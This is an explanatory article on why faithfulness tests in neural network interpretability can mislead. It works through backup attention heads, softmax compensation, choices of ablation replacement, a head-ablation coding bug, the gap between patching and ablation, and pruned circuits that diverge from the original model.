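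This can't catch every failure. In the three-item example, the "yes" stays constant until the score reaches zero, so the slope and the bend are both zero and the estimate gives item 2 no effect. The same can happen when attention is almost entirely on one token. AtP* handles this by computing the exact softmax again whenever the patch changes attention scores.

A researcher can also measure some effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, did this in two settings. On a single prompt, they measured a sample of components, shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error, and used the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. In a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this lowered the error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing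 time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from separate prompts cut the error of the uncorrected averages by 75 to 79%.

The averages improved more because a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task, so an approximation checked on a sample is reasonable for a claim about average effects on that task. The sample should include the components with the largest estimates and a random selection of the rest, because a few components can account for most of the error (four accounted for 80% of it in a GPT-2 example). *AtP* patches random subsets of the low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on the effects it may have missed. If 300 randomly chosen low-scoring components are patched one at a time and none has a sizeable effect, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of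 all such components do.

A sample from one task doesn't validate the approximation on another, and good average estimates don't establish what caused a particular answer. Exact tests are usually practical for a single answer because an audit involves only a few items. Checking five highlighted sentences against five random ones takes ten extra runs of the model, or twenty if each sentence is zeroed in one run and deleted in another.

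## When do the faithfulness tests themselves mislead?

Removing a component can leave the output unchanged even when the model uses that component, because the rest of the network can compensate. Suppose one component writes 1 to the output, and a second writes 1 minus whatever the first wrote. Normally the second writes 0, so removing it has no effect. Removing the first has no effect either, because the second then writes 1. Only removing both lowers the output to 0.

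### Backup heads

GPT-2 small has attention heads that behave much like this. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and three heads called name movers copy that name to the output. On such sentences, the correct name outscores the other by 2.57 on average. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss by raising their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

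Testing heads one at a time can miss such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that an inactive backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and removal effects in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's removal effect before and after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

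A growing effect suggests that a head is a backup but doesn't prove that it did the repairing. To check, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that these heads couldn't compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. An auditor can likewise look for joint damage that exceeds the sum of the separate effects, then freeze the suspected backups. The ranking is less reliable elsewhere. Over twelve tests covering four mechanisms, its rank agreement with the repair each head actually performed averaged only 0.12.

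Components can even switch from helping to hurting when others are removed. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied the same task but replaced heads' activations with those from prompts in which no name repeats. Replacing the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the margin by 4.75, yet replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Together, the other 118 heads added 1.44 to the margin when the 26 were intact and subtracted 1.08 when the 26 were replaced. Anyone reporting a removal effect therefore has to state which other components were working.

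### When softmax does the repairing

Attention can compensate for a removed score without any backup head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens. Their attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. The first two tokens carry the same information. Removing either one's raw score before the softmax moves all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third token, and the output drops to 0.

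By contrast, zeroing either of the first two value vectors with the weights fixed cuts the output to 0.5. If zeroing a token's value changes the output but removing its score does not, its weight has probably shifted to another token. Removing both tokens' scores together will show whether it has.

Gradients miss the effect for the same reason. If aⱼ is a token's score, sⱼ its weight and gⱼ the slope of the output z with respect to that weight, then

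∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Tokens with the same slope cancel out of the sum. If the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and the values are the same as before, the slope with respect to the first weight is 1, but the slope with respect to the first score is only 0.49 × 0.02 ≈ 0.01.

Edin and colleagues' correction, GIM, runs the model normally but computes the softmax gradients at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. At their temperature of 2, the weights in this example become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The slope for the first score rises to about 0.04, ignoring a constant factor shared by every score.

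GIM makes two other corrections. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as fixed, so that removing one component doesn't rescale the others. It also halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if x = 3, then 4x · 5x = 180, and setting x to zero removes 180. The slope at x = 3 is 120, so multiplying the slope by the change in x gives 360, twice the true effect.

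Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular behaviour. GIM's average score was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task and 0.27 for random choice. The score measures a circuit's performance relative to the full model's, so a value above 1 means the circuit outperformed the model, partly by leaving out components that hurt performance. On a second measure, which compares a circuit's behaviour with the model's, GIM only matched the earlier method. The softmax correction seems to be the least important of the three, because in tests on input words, leaving it out usually changed the scores much less than leaving out either of the others.

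The problem appears to be common. Edin and colleagues found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts mean little, because they depend on thresholds chosen only to give a countable set of cases. The joint effect is also not always the right one to measure. If the change under study would alter only one of the two scores, the individual effect is the right measure, even when it is zero.

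### What takes the place of the missing part?

The result of an ablation also depends on what the researcher puts in the gap.

| Replacement | What stays in place | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The weights, if the researcher zeroes only the vector | It also removes any constant output that the network relies on for every input |
| Average over a dataset | The component's usual output | The average may be unlike any real activation |
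| Value from another prompt (resampling) | Whatever the two prompts have in common | A real value can end up in an unreal combination |
| Deletion with rescaling | The total weight of one | The other items' contributions grow |

Suppose a component always outputs a number between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. Zeroing it changes its output by about 5, but replacing it with its average changes its output by at most 1. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing removes both the average and the variation around it, while replacing the output with its average removes only the variation. If zeroing has a large effect and averaging has none, this suggests that the network depends on the component's average output rather than on anything the component computed about the particular input.

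*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with averages in place of zeros to check whether its findings depend on zeroing. The choice of replacement can also change which explanation method looks best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient methods that did well when the test replaced activations with those from another prompt did much worse when it replaced them with zeros.

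A more serious problem is that the altered network may do something it never does on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a tiny classifier that takes four numbers and assigns class A if its score is positive. One of its units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The possible inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B, and the unit outputs zero on all four.

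A researcher might try to turn a B into an A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the classifier now labels it A. But the whole score comes from the unit that is inactive on every real input, so this result doesn't show how the classifier normally recognises an A.

Replacing an input with an average can also mislead. The average of the two A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the classifier scores 0, although it recognises both originals. Someone who replaced an A input with this average would conclude that the variation between the two was essential, when either input is enough.

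Units that are active only during the intervention can signal this kind of false effect. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered activations lie from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts, since a change that looks harmless in one context can alter the answer in another. Distance alone doesn't prove that a result is wrong, because later layers may ignore the direction of the change. Repeating the test with a different replacement also helps. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that results depend on the metric and on the reference texts or images, and that papers often don't state these choices.

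### Removing a slice that belongs to no head

A programming error can also make an ablation remove the wrong thing. In GPT-2, each attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side, so each head has its own slice of numbers. One matrix then mixes these slices into the vector that enters the residual stream, and every number in that vector can contain something from every head.

Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (4, 2). Correctly removing the first head, before the mixing, gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after the mixing gives (0, 2), which is not the result of removing either head.

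Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of four words, and a head's effect was the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects from the faulty and correct versions correlated at 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap.

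The faulty results don't look suspicious, because they also produce a ranking with a clear top five. The error is visible in the input to the mixing matrix, which the faulty ablation leaves unchanged. A short automated check can confirm that the ablation zeroes one head's slice of that input and leaves the others unchanged.

Huang also shows that accuracy can hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying problems right and none of the arithmetic problems used for comparison. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so every ablation looks harmless on arithmetic. But individually removing the five heads that mattered most for copying lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by an average of about 0.27. When accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, researchers should recheck a null result with log-probabilities.

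Huang chose the five heads on 100 examples and tested them on another 100, to avoid selecting heads that only looked important by chance. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads matched the effect of the selected five.

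These controls show that the heads matter for copying, but not that their role is specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139 (p = 0.078 against random heads). In a larger run planned in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, however, the selected heads passed this test. All the ablations used zeros, so repeating them with averages would help rule out effects of unfamiliar activations.

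### Sufficient under patching, unnecessary under ablation

Researchers often treat patching and ablation as two ways of measuring a component's importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they measure different quantities, even in a simplified network with no backups. The network computes

F(x) = F₀(x) + Σ αᵢ(x)vᵢ

where vᵢ is the fixed direction in which component i writes, αᵢ(x) is how much it writes on prompt x, and F₀ is everything else. The answer depends on whether a score is positive or negative, and each unit of vᵢ adds a fixed amount βᵢ to that score. For two prompts A and B with opposite scores, the effects on B's score are:

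- patching component i from A into B: βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))
- ablating component i in B: −βᵢαᵢ(B)

Patching measures the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and ablation measures its output on one of them, so the size of one result doesn't limit the size of the other.

Suppose the score is the sum of two components, each of which writes 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B. The scores are 2 and −1. Patching either component from A into B gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either one in B gives −0.5, which doesn't. So either component is enough to change the answer on B, but neither is needed to keep it. Conversely, a component that writes 3 on both prompts has no effect when patched, but ablating it could flip the answer.

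The result assumes that components write along fixed directions and their outputs add up, that removing one component leaves the others unchanged, and that the score is a linear function of the sum. The second assumption is the weakest in a transformer, because ablating a head changes what the feed-forward network in the same layer receives. Khemais measured this disturbance for 39 sets of removed components in five small trained networks. The simplified theory predicted the network's answer less often when the disturbance was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 sets showed a clear cut-off between success and failure, but it didn't hold in the other 25.

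Patching and ablation disagreed, as predicted, in another small transformer trained on the same task. Patching the first feed-forward layer's output moved the score 104% of the way to its value on the other prompt and changed the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the weights that produce that output still left 57% of answers correct. This pattern suggests that several components contribute to the answer. The natural follow-up is to ablate all the components that patching identifies, first separately and then together.

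Patching can also give different results depending on its direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared copying a head's activation from a normal run into a corrupted one, to restore the behaviour, with copying it the other way, to break it. Restoring one of GPT-2's name movers raised the margin by 2.575, more than for any other head. Breaking the same head lowered the margin by only 0.294, ranking it twelfth. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring them alone did almost nothing, because the corrupted prompt had no repeated name to detect.

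The gap between the two results, called an interaction, measures how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the network. It vanishes if the later layers respond linearly, and it tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. The two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996 for prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but the correlation was 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium. Running the patch in both directions therefore shows whether a ranking depends on the direction.

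### Circuits that work but don't match the model

A circuit can pass a sufficiency test and still compute the answer differently from the model. Some of the clearest cases come from weight-sparse transformers, in which most parameters are zero. Gao and colleagues proposed them in 2025 to make networks easier to understand. An automatic pruning procedure searches for a small set of nodes (individual activations) that can do a narrow task with every other node fixed at its average or at zero. These circuits are often small enough to read, and a replication confirmed that they are usually smaller than those from ordinary models.

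But the same replication also found a circuit for a nonsensical task: after a phrase such as "when Leo ran", predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to exceed 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting "he" or "she". The search had evidently assembled a new mechanism from the model's existing parts, since there was no reason for the original model to contain one for this task.

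Another circuit, for choosing "he" or "she", uses a single attention head to move information from the name. In the original model, that head attends strongly to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every token, but the answer is still correct because the circuit keeps only the parts of the value vectors that respond to names. The circuit therefore selects the name through the value vectors instead of the attention weights that multiply them, so a researcher who described the circuit correctly would be wrong about how the model works.

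Pruning can also change what an individual node represents. One node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the original model. Comparing activations before and after pruning reveals such changes.

New inputs are another good test. The replication pruned a model 100 times from different random starting points, using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by looking at either name. The original model also handled sentences with two names of the same gender, giving the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of the 77 circuits that performed well in training, many gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on these sentences because they had learned to use the wrong name.

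Removing everything outside the circuit at once makes it easier to miss nodes whose effects cancel. If two discarded nodes contribute +5 and −5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone moves it by 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore sets a stricter standard: the important components must still produce the model's output when any subset of the others is present. Trying every subset is impossible, so the method turns the unimportant components down by random amounts and checks the output each time. A circuit that depends on a cancellation is likely to fail some of these checks.

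Layer normalisation can also make a faithfulness test misleading. Pruning a network shrinks its activations, so normalisation amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can do what originally took many. Freezing the normalisation divisors at their original values prevents this. With the divisors frozen, circuits in the replication had to be much larger to reach the same performance. In the larger of two models, those circuits also did better on sentences with two names of the same gender, but in the smaller one they did worse.
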